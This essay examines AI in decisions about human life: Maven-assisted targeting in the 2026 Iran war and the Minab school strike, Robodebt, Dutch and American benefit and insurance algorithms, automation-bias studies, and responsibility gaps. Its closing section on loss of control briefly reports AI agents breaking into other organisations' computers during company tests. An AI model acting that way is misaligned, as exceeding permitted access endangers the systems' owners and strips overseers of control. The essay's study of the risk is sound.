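Israel used AI to sift intelligence for its attacks on Iran in the twelve-day war of June 2025, according to Israeli officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Far more is on the record about the use of AI in the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, because American commanders were proud of their software and talked about it.

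The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other reports into one picture of the battlefield. It can list and rank possible targets, and suggest which unit and weapon to use against each. A commander then selects a target and a plan by clicking on a screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) takes much of this description from a public talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said openly that AI tools were helping his forces decide faster than the enemy could react.

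American and Israeli forces hit over 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was among the dead. The first day's strikes averaged one target every 86 seconds, but each target may have been reviewed for longer than that, since many teams worked at once and officers had prepared many of the strikes in advance. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days.

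Maven "supported almost all" of the 13,500 American strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), which linked the figure to Reuters. "Supported" would cover both a bunker that analysts chose ten years ago and Maven merely displayed, and a missile launcher that Maven found that morning. Reports also leave unclear the role of Claude, the language model then working inside Maven. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

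Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own and that commanders decide on every strike. By that account, it has only the lowest degree of delegation. Nobody has published how often commanders reject Maven's suggestions or how long they spend on each, so outsiders cannot tell whether commanders are making the decisions or approving Maven's by habit.

### The school at Minab

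On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian deaths, named at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

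At first, people familiar with American targeting blamed human error. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the base was probably on a list of fixed targets that analysts had built over decades, and that they had missed the new walls and separate entrance visible in satellite images. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare old and new images pixel by pixel and an internet search would have found the school.

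Later reports attributed a larger role to AI in the strike on the Iranian school. In September 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), citing American media, said that Pentagon investigators had found faulty intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI. An analyst had noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. In October EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

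These accounts can be reconciled. People may have put the base on the list and failed to correct the entry, Maven may have returned the same entry as a recommendation, and an officer may have assumed from this that somebody had checked it. In that case, the machine's recommendation would have repeated a human mistake. But nearly all the evidence comes from unnamed officials, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

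Central Command and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven so that it can flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying Bloomberg. The army had relied on software to catch errors, and its remedy still relies partly on software. This may well work, though Maven still cannot correct the official intelligence databases itself.

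A clearer example of a machine starting an attack comes from the 2019 American raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). The strike killed two men and tore an arm off a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. A person gave the order, but he would not have known the vehicle was there without the software. The United States keeps secret how many of its strikes in Iraq and Syria began this way.

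### Robodebt in Australia

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to recover money from people it thought had been overpaid benefits. The system used simple income averaging, not modern AI.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office, however, mostly held totals for the year. Robodebt went wrong when it used the yearly figure to guess the fortnightly ones:

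1. The computer compared a person's yearly earnings, as employers had reported them to the tax office, with what the person had declared to the benefits agency.
2. If the figures differed, it sent a letter asking the person to explain, sometimes about jobs from five years earlier.
3. If the person did not reply, or no longer had the payslips, it spread the earnings evenly over the period of the job or the whole year.
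4. It recalculated the benefit for each fortnight from this average and demanded the difference.

For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly declaring that she earned nothing. Her average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the computer treats her as having hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights and calculates a debt for benefits to which she was fully entitled. The method gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, who seldom need unemployment benefits.

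Officials had used averages before, but when a case was in doubt they had usually asked employers for the real figures. Robodebt passed that work to the recipients. The agency had investigated about 20,000 cases a year, and at its height Robodebt sent out about that many letters a week. In the most automated phase, the computer raised debts before any official had considered the case, and only the recipient could stop it.

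Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful, and the government conceded as much in court in November 2019. In 2021 a federal judge, Bernard Murphy, said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023. Holmes heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

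The government repaid what it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. A settlement in 2020 added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the court's approval, which would bring total compensation to A$587 million, excluding refunds.

Australia kept automating its benefits. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that another system had led to the unlawful cancellation of 964 jobseekers' payments between 2022 and 2024. The law had changed to require an official to consider each person's circumstances before payments were cancelled, but the government had not updated the system.

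### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration used a program that learned from data, though the worst of the harm came from what people did afterwards. Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the administration checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 a risk model scored applications for the likelihood of a mistake or fraud. It was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International described in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) how this gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores.

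The applications with the highest scores went to an official, who did not learn why they had scored high. The administration often stopped a family's payments while it investigated. If the official found a missing document or an unpaid share of the childcare bill, the administration could demand the whole year's benefit back. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not show that she had paid her own €300 might owe the full €12,000. Officials who suspected intent or gross negligence, often on very little evidence, also refused to let parents repay in affordable instalments. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

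The model was only used to select people for checks, which is the lowest degree of delegation. It never flagged many of the families, who lost their benefits because a special anti-fraud team suspected whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to all their clients, guilty or not. The scandal is therefore weaker evidence for Leo's claim than its reputation suggests, though it supports his worry about programs that appear neutral.

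A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice" and blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. The data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021.

Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents were affected. By 2025 some 69,000 had applied for redress, and the administration had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000 and can claim more for greater losses, so the scheme will cost the state billions of euros. Many parents have waited years for a full settlement, and some lost their homes or marriages.

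### Insurance refusals in the United States

American health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment they consider unnecessary, and a refusal can determine whether a patient gets it. The best-known algorithm in this field is nH Predict, from a company owned by UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. It compares a patient's age, diagnosis, home situation and mobility with those of millions of earlier patients, and estimates how many days the patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Staff use the estimate to plan the discharge. If the insurer stops paying, a doctor employed by the company signs the refusal.

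The program is officially advisory, but Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters for the medical news site STAT, found in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. That is less than five hours on a 20-day stay, so employees who wanted to keep their jobs had little room to disagree with the prediction. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide and that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's rules and the patient's needs.

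Families of two patients who died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the program has an error rate of 90%, because patients who appeal its refusals win about nine times in ten. That measure is misleading because only about 0.2% of patients appeal, according to the same lawsuit, and those with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal. Still, the 90% figure suggests that many people with good cases never appealed. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, which promised that doctors and clinical staff would make the decisions. Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit in Kentucky over the same program.

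The lawsuit against Cigna concerns a simpler system, PxDx, which checks the diagnosis on a bill against a list of those for which Cigna will pay for that test or procedure. When it finds no match, a company doctor can reject the bill together with many others. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system is not AI, that it speeds up payment for cheap, common tests, and that the patients have already had the treatment. So a refusal usually leaves a patient with a bill rather than without care. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue.

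Those rulings let the plaintiffs seek evidence but did not settle whether a program or a doctor had made the decisions. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot have read the patient's file, so it seems fair to say that PxDx makes the decisions, subject to a doctor's veto. Whether nH Predict does the same depends on internal instructions that the public has seen only in part.

### Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval

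In January 2026 the American government began its own trial, called WISeR, in Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Medicare has traditionally paid for most treatments without asking doctors to seek approval first. The trial introduces such checks in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington until the end of 2031. It exempts emergency care and covers a short list of services that officials think doctors overuse, including skin substitutes for wounds, nerve stimulators and some knee operations.

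A doctor sends in a request for approval with the patient's records, and a private company's software compares them with Medicare's rules. If they match, the company can approve the request quickly. If they do not, only a qualified clinician can refuse it. A doctor who skips the request can still treat the patient, but faces a review before Medicare pays.

This is close to what Leo asks for in civil life, because the machine can help a patient but needs a person's agreement to refuse her treatment. But the companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when they stop unnecessary treatment, so they earn more by refusing more. Medicare says it adjusts the payments for quality and audits the decisions. Even so, a clinician whose employer profits from refusals may not be much of a check on software that recommends them.

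### Where Leo's claim is true

If "decisions concerning human life" includes decisions about how people live, Leo's sentence is literally true. Australia's Robodebt scheme imposed debts on people whose cases no official had considered, and the Ombudsman's findings show that the country was still automating benefit decisions badly long after the scheme ended. None of this required advanced technology, which suggests that a government could heed every warning about AI and still hand over to machines the kind of decisions that troubled Leo.

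If he meant decisions to kill, the claim is plausible but unproven. American officials describe Maven as an advisory tool, the Israeli army says the same of Lavender, and Ukrainian manufacturers say a person makes the final decision to strike. If the six officers' testimony is true, Leo is right, because he spoke of entrusting decisions, and an officer who only checks that a target is male has entrusted the rest of the decision to the machine. Their accounts carry some weight because they are detailed and broadly consistent, and several of the officers admitted to taking part. But they cover only a few weeks of one war, and the Israeli army has not released the records that could confirm or refute them.

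## Whether human approval keeps the decision and the blame with people

Armies, insurers and benefits offices usually answer complaints about machine decisions by pointing to the person who approves them. Leo relies on such a person too, since he wants human control over lethal force and human oversight of other decisions that affect life and freedom. David Kirchhoffer, an ethicist whom OSV News interviewed when the encyclical came out, wanted human oversight at key decision points in every AI system, with moral responsibility resting on the people involved. For this to work, those people have to stop bad decisions, and it has to be fair to blame them when one gets through.

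### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite signs that it is wrong, has already led to deaths in war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the automated identification system of Patriot missile batteries made mistakes and the crews' procedures favoured the automatic settings. The two accidents killed three people. The bias can also lead an operator to miss a problem and do nothing because no alarm has gone off.

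Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust a program too little, which can lead a reviewer to overturn correct results. It is the opposite of automation bias, which leads a reviewer to let a program's errors through. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the *Vincennes* disaster of 1988 as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that the warship's computer had correctly identified the Iranian airliner, but the crew overruled it.

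### What the experiments found

In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

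People changed their answers 23% of the time. The researchers estimated that those who knew least about AI changed their answer to follow its advice in 20% of cases, those with a little knowledge in 25%, and those who knew most in 16%. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, though, and many participants had good reason to take advice, since they got only 53% right in the practice rounds, barely better than chance.

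In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of the 702 civilians in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested as when told it was still in testing.

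The researchers think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but admit that they cannot prove it. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates their algorithm aversion because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include people who kept an answer the AI agreed with.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone war in which people identified targets much less accurately after a robot disagreed with them. In one experiment, the researchers reminded 135 participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them a rapid series of pictures marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. Participants saw one picture again without its symbol and had to remember which it was. A robot then gave its opinion, which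 they did not know was random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their decision on whether to fire a missile in 61.9% of cases. Their identifications were right 72.1% of the time before the robot gave its opinion, but only 53.8% of the time after it disagreed.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an experiment with 81 Australian officer cadets, who were much harder to influence. The cadets watched films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those that AI software adds to a camera feed, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no significant difference to the cadets' decisions. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be mistaken, and the cadets could see for themselves whether the stranger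 held a rifle or a camera.

Experts can also defer to a machine when the evidence is hard to read. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

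The 44 doctors in a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, but errors in ChatGPT's suggestions still lowered their diagnostic scores. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult the suggestions, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors who received unaltered suggestions scored 84.9%, while those who received suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would have done better on their own.

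These results are less contradictory than they look, because the Australian cadets could check the label against what they saw, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to go on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the bias was weaker or absent where experts did tasks from their own work. The mammogram study is an exception to that pattern, but it fits the idea that people defer most when they cannot easily check, which is also when an office most needs a reviewer.

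The best evidence against automation bias in targeting comes from *Black Box Warfare*. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the program, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias.

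This should make critics of military AI less confident that officers approve its targets with little scrutiny. But the experiments compared trust in a program with trust in human officers, and a participant could trust the program less and still approve most of its mistakes. Some of the officers who described Lavender also say their commanders demanded more targets by nightfall, a pressure that no one in the experiments faced.

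Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets AI can find. In his example, a human team finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. The law permits an army to attack lawful targets but does not oblige it to, and armies have often limited their attacks partly because they could not find more targets. An officer could carefully review each of those 50 targets and still take part in far more destruction than anyone had decided on.

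### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

Suppose a program decides 100,000 benefit claims and gets 5,000 wrong. A reviewer checks every result and catches 20% of the errors, which corrects 1,000 and leaves 4,000. She also wrongly overturns 2% of the 95,000 correct results, which adds 1,900 new errors. The office ends up with 5,900 errors, 900 more than without the review.

To break even, she would have to correct as many errors as she adds. That means catching 1,900 of the 5,000, or 38%. In general, if a program's error rate is *e* and the reviewer wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct results, she must catch more than *f*(1 − *e*)/*e* of its errors. With *f* at 2%, the figures are:

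| Program's errors in 100,000 cases | Correct results wrongly overturned | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,800 | 18% |
| 5,000 | 1,900 | 38% |
| 3,000 | 1,940 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 1,960 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1,980 | impossible |

So the more accurate the program is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve its results. If the program makes 1,000 errors, a reviewer who caught every one would still leave the office with 1,980, nearly twice as many, because she would overturn that many correct results. She could reduce the total only by overturning correct results much less often.

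This arithmetic counts all errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for small sums of money but not for killing. Suppose the program recommends air strikes and the reviewer can only cancel them. With the rates in the first example, she prevents 1,000 wrongful strikes and cancels 1,900 justified ones. If a wrongful strike is more than 1.9 times as bad as cancelling a justified one, her review is worthwhile even though it raises the number of errors. Most people would put the ratio far higher. A human veto is therefore easiest to defend for decisions to kill, where Leo most wants one, provided the human can't add attacks.

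### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight often make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the machine, and others require "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require.

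An agency can evade a ban on fully automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve". Even officials who can overrule a program often do so badly. American judges, for example, have frequently overridden scores that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and often treated black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Explaining a program's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Green adds that governments buy these programs because they outperform officials, then ask the same officials to spot the programs' mistakes, which is harder than making the original decision.

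Green's larger complaint is that oversight makes bad systems look respectable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, despite its own doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, as long as the judges kept discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green objects that if the score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's doubts about it still matter.

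Human oversight can also shift blame onto the front-line staff who use a system. After Detroit police arrested an innocent black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief called their investigative work sloppy, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the blame belonged mainly to the chief and the companies, because they had given officers such a tool.

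Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why a program suits a decision and provide evidence that human review of the program works. The public would have to see and approve both before the agency could use the program. Leo asks for something similar in paragraph 109 of the encyclical, where he objects to confining communities to "mere oversight after the standards have been set elsewhere" (in the Vatican's English text). But Green would let a reliable program decide largely or entirely alone when a decision needs no discretion. Leo might not, if the decision affected someone's life or freedom.

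Defenders of oversight reply that most reviewers have had too little training, time and information, and that employers can provide all three. Some evidence supports them. The West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many risk scores that a technical fault had distorted, a case Green himself cites. He also accepts that people do better when they must make a provisional decision before seeing the program's. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists working with AI did at least as well as pairs of radiologists without it.

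The Pakistani trial suggests that training helps less than its supporters hope. Reviewers also need time to read each file, but giving them enough removes much of the saving that made the program attractive. Spending ten minutes on each of 100,000 cases takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten full-time staff for a year, while spending 20 seconds on each takes about 560 hours. An office under pressure to cut costs will be tempted towards 20 seconds, which will still count as human oversight under its rules.

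Green seems right that nobody should assume review works, but the defenders are right that it sometimes does, and an employer can test whether it does. Airports already test their screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage and records whether the screener notices. A benefits office could plant known errors and known correct results among its real cases and measure how many of each the reviewer overturns. The calculation above requires those two figures.

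### What European law requires

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. European regulators have explained that a token gesture is not enough and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

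The EU's highest court addressed token human approval on 7 December 2023 in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after Schufa gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score was calculated, Schufa explained only in general terms, arguing that it merely supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, borrowers could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency did not have to say.

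The ruling concerns scores that one company supplies to another, but its reasoning applies more widely. If officials refuse nearly everyone who gets a poor score from a program, signing the refusals does not make them human decisions. The court considered how much the score influenced the outcome, and Leo's critics and supporters should do the same.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about what human oversight involves. It requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers or judge claims for public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, nobody may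 normally act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

These requirements do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744. The EU published that law on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for jobs, credit and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association.

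Even then, Green's criticism will apply to Article 14, because the article requires makers to enable people to notice automation bias but does not require anyone to measure how many errors those people catch. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it will not cover the lethal decisions that most concern Leo.

### The responsibility gap

Oversight is also supposed to ensure that someone can answer for a bad result. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that with some machines nobody can. His argument runs roughly as follows:

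1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she knew enough about what was happening and had enough control to prevent it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator answers for ignoring the manual, and the manufacturer answers if the machine does not do what the manual promises.
3. A machine that learns from experience changes its own behaviour, so neither its makers nor its users can fully predict or control what it will do.
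4. When such a machine causes a harm that nobody could foresee, nobody had the knowledge and control that blame requires.
5. The machine cannot take the blame either, so the harm has no culprit.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept that its traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover them.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose wrong targets, and the more it decides for itself, the less its choices can be attributed to them. The officer who sent it accepted a risk, but did not order this attack and could not have predicted it. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just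 war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

Matthias's third step is weaker today than it looks. Many AI systems stop learning before release, so testers can examine the same version that people will use. It may still behave unexpectedly, but people can estimate in advance how often it will fail. Sparrow's argument also depends on a weapon that chooses with considerable independence, so it applies less easily to a program that recommends targets to an officer.

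### Commanders, designers and institutions

The most common reply to Sparrow is that commanders already answer for things they cannot fully predict. An officer who shells a town does not know where each shell will land, but he is to blame if he had no good reason to accept the danger to civilians. On this view, deploying a weapon that often misidentifies people is reckless, whoever it hits. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens went further in 2015 and proposed that a senior officer formally accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Someone would then always be accountable. But if the officer had been careful and the weapon failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, punishing him would be unfair, though it would satisfy the public.

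Deborah Johnson, an American philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that machines do not create a gap in responsibility by themselves, because people decide how to design them, how thoroughly to test them and who must answer for them. A company that releases a system whose behaviour it cannot predict has made a choice, and others can blame it for that. This argument is convincing when the company cut corners, but less so when it tested honestly, disclosed an error rate and sold the system to a buyer who then used it for something else.

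Institutions can be held responsible for harm without proof that any individual was guilty. Under the laws of war, a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may have to pay compensation, even if no court can convict a particular soldier. Similarly, Australia repaid the money Robodebt had taken, regardless of who in the government was at fault. Victims get money and perhaps an explanation, but not necessarily anyone to blame, which matters to many of them. Officials may also be less careful if only the treasury pays.

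Human reviewers complicate all three replies, because they are the easiest people to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software never identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road, and Uber's safety driver, who was employed to watch the road and intervene, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also faulted Uber for poor safety management and for failing to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

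She did neglect her job, so the sentence was not obviously unjust. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, watching a machine that nearly always works, and the company had more power than she did to change the task. Reviewers may also not feel responsible for what they approve. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to protect themselves from guilt. An approval step can therefore leave a reviewer with the legal blame but little sense of having decided anything.

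### Whether a traceable chain closes the gap

The traceable chain of responsibility that Leo requires helps with the problem Green found in Detroit, where each party blamed another. If the record shows who bought the software, what the seller told them about its accuracy and who ignored the warnings, it is harder to put all the blame on the last officer who used it. Kahn and colleagues doubt the claim that officers using Lavender had only seconds for each target. They think its errors reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a good record would identify the people who set that level.

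However, a record cannot create fault where there was none. An inquiry into the strike on the school in Minab, for example, might identify everyone who left the outdated record uncorrected or relied on Maven to catch the error, and find that each deserved only a little blame for a small, understandable mistake. None of these mistakes seems proportionate to the deaths of so many children.

Some philosophers therefore ask for more than a chain of named people. They want a system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who understood it and could influence it, a condition that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls "tracing". Leo's demand for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" comes close to this. Requiring tracing before a system goes into use would prevent many gaps in responsibility, because an army that could not name such a person could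 not use the system.

The person would need to know how often the program fails, in what circumstances, and how many of its failures the reviewers catch. She would not need to understand every calculation inside it, which Leo admits nobody does. If she approved the program knowing that it wrongly marked one person in ten and that officers rarely corrected it, she could not claim that the victims were unforeseeable. She would be to blame for accepting that error rate, even if she never knew who the victims were.

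Some harm would still occur that careful people had not foreseen, despite testing for it. This also happens without machines, as when a soldier fires at someone any reasonable person would have taken for an attacker. Most legal systems do not punish him, and few people conclude that all soldiering is wrong. Sparrow might answer that a machine could make such cases far more common, and that an army that knows this in advance has less of an excuse. Leo's October demand for institutions that can hear a complaint and order a remedy may matter more to the victims than the chain of responsibility, because these institutions would not have to find a guilty person first.

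## Whether people can keep control of AI, and whether to slow it

Approval steps and chains of responsibility help only if people can stop a machine once they decide to. In the August address, Leo asked whether they would still be able to in future, and left the question open. The worst outcome would be loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. That has not happened, but in 2026 AI agents, programs that work through long tasks by themselves, broke into other organisations' computers during tests at two leading companies. Some people in the industry asked for a slowdown that year.

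### A warning from 1970

The fear that humanity will become the "victim" of its own inventions, to use Leo's word, is older than AI. In paragraph 94 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo quotes a speech that Paul VI, pope from 1963 to 1978, gave in Rome to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization. Paul VI (1970), in *Visit of Pope Paul VI to the FAO*, told the delegates that the most extraordinary scientific, technical and economic advances "will in the long run go against man" unless moral and social progress accompanies them.

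Paul VI was talking about hunger, pollution and weapons. He praised new high-yield grains but feared an ecological catastrophe, and asked whether mastery of matter would lead to an "explosion of death". He said that people had taken millennia to learn to dominate nature, and that it was now time for man to "dominate his domination".

These dangers all come from machines that work as their owners intended. A bomb goes off because somebody drops it, and a factory can poison a river while running exactly as designed. The harm comes from human malice, greed or carelessness, so moral progress is a sensible remedy. Leo's August question raises a further problem, because even a conscientious engineer could lose control of a system she did not understand.

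### What the encyclical says about control

Leo writes in paragraph 98 that AI is "cultivated" more than built, which is why a person might not understand an AI system. An engineer who builds a bridge chooses each part and knows what it is for. The developers of a language model choose the data and what to reward, but the model's rules emerge from training, and nobody can yet read most of them. Developers therefore learn how a model behaves largely by testing it, and a test covers only the situations somebody thought to include.

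Companies try to keep AI under control through alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the aims that people intend. Leo argues in paragraph 107 that alignment is not enough if a few people choose the values. A perfectly aligned system would do what its owner wanted, even if that was something terrible. But open debate about values would not solve the technical problem, because developers might still fail to make a system follow the values that a parliament had agreed on.

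In paragraph 110 of the encyclical, Leo writes that AI must be "disarmed", a word he used again in October before the weapons talks in Geneva. The paragraph comes long before the passage on war, so he presumably means more than weapons. He may be thinking of the race between companies and between states. If so, the comparison with disarmament is helpful, because states that disarm usually want their rivals to disarm too.

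### Slower adoption and a pause in development

In paragraph 106, Leo says that "a slower pace in adopting AI" can be a form of responsible care. He is referring to adoption, such as a hospital buying a program to read scans, rather than development, such as a company training a new and more capable model. A government could slow either one without the other. It could make its benefits offices wait three years before using any new model while companies went on training them, or it could stop the training and let the offices install whatever already existed.

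People who call for a pause on AI usually want to pause its development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause.

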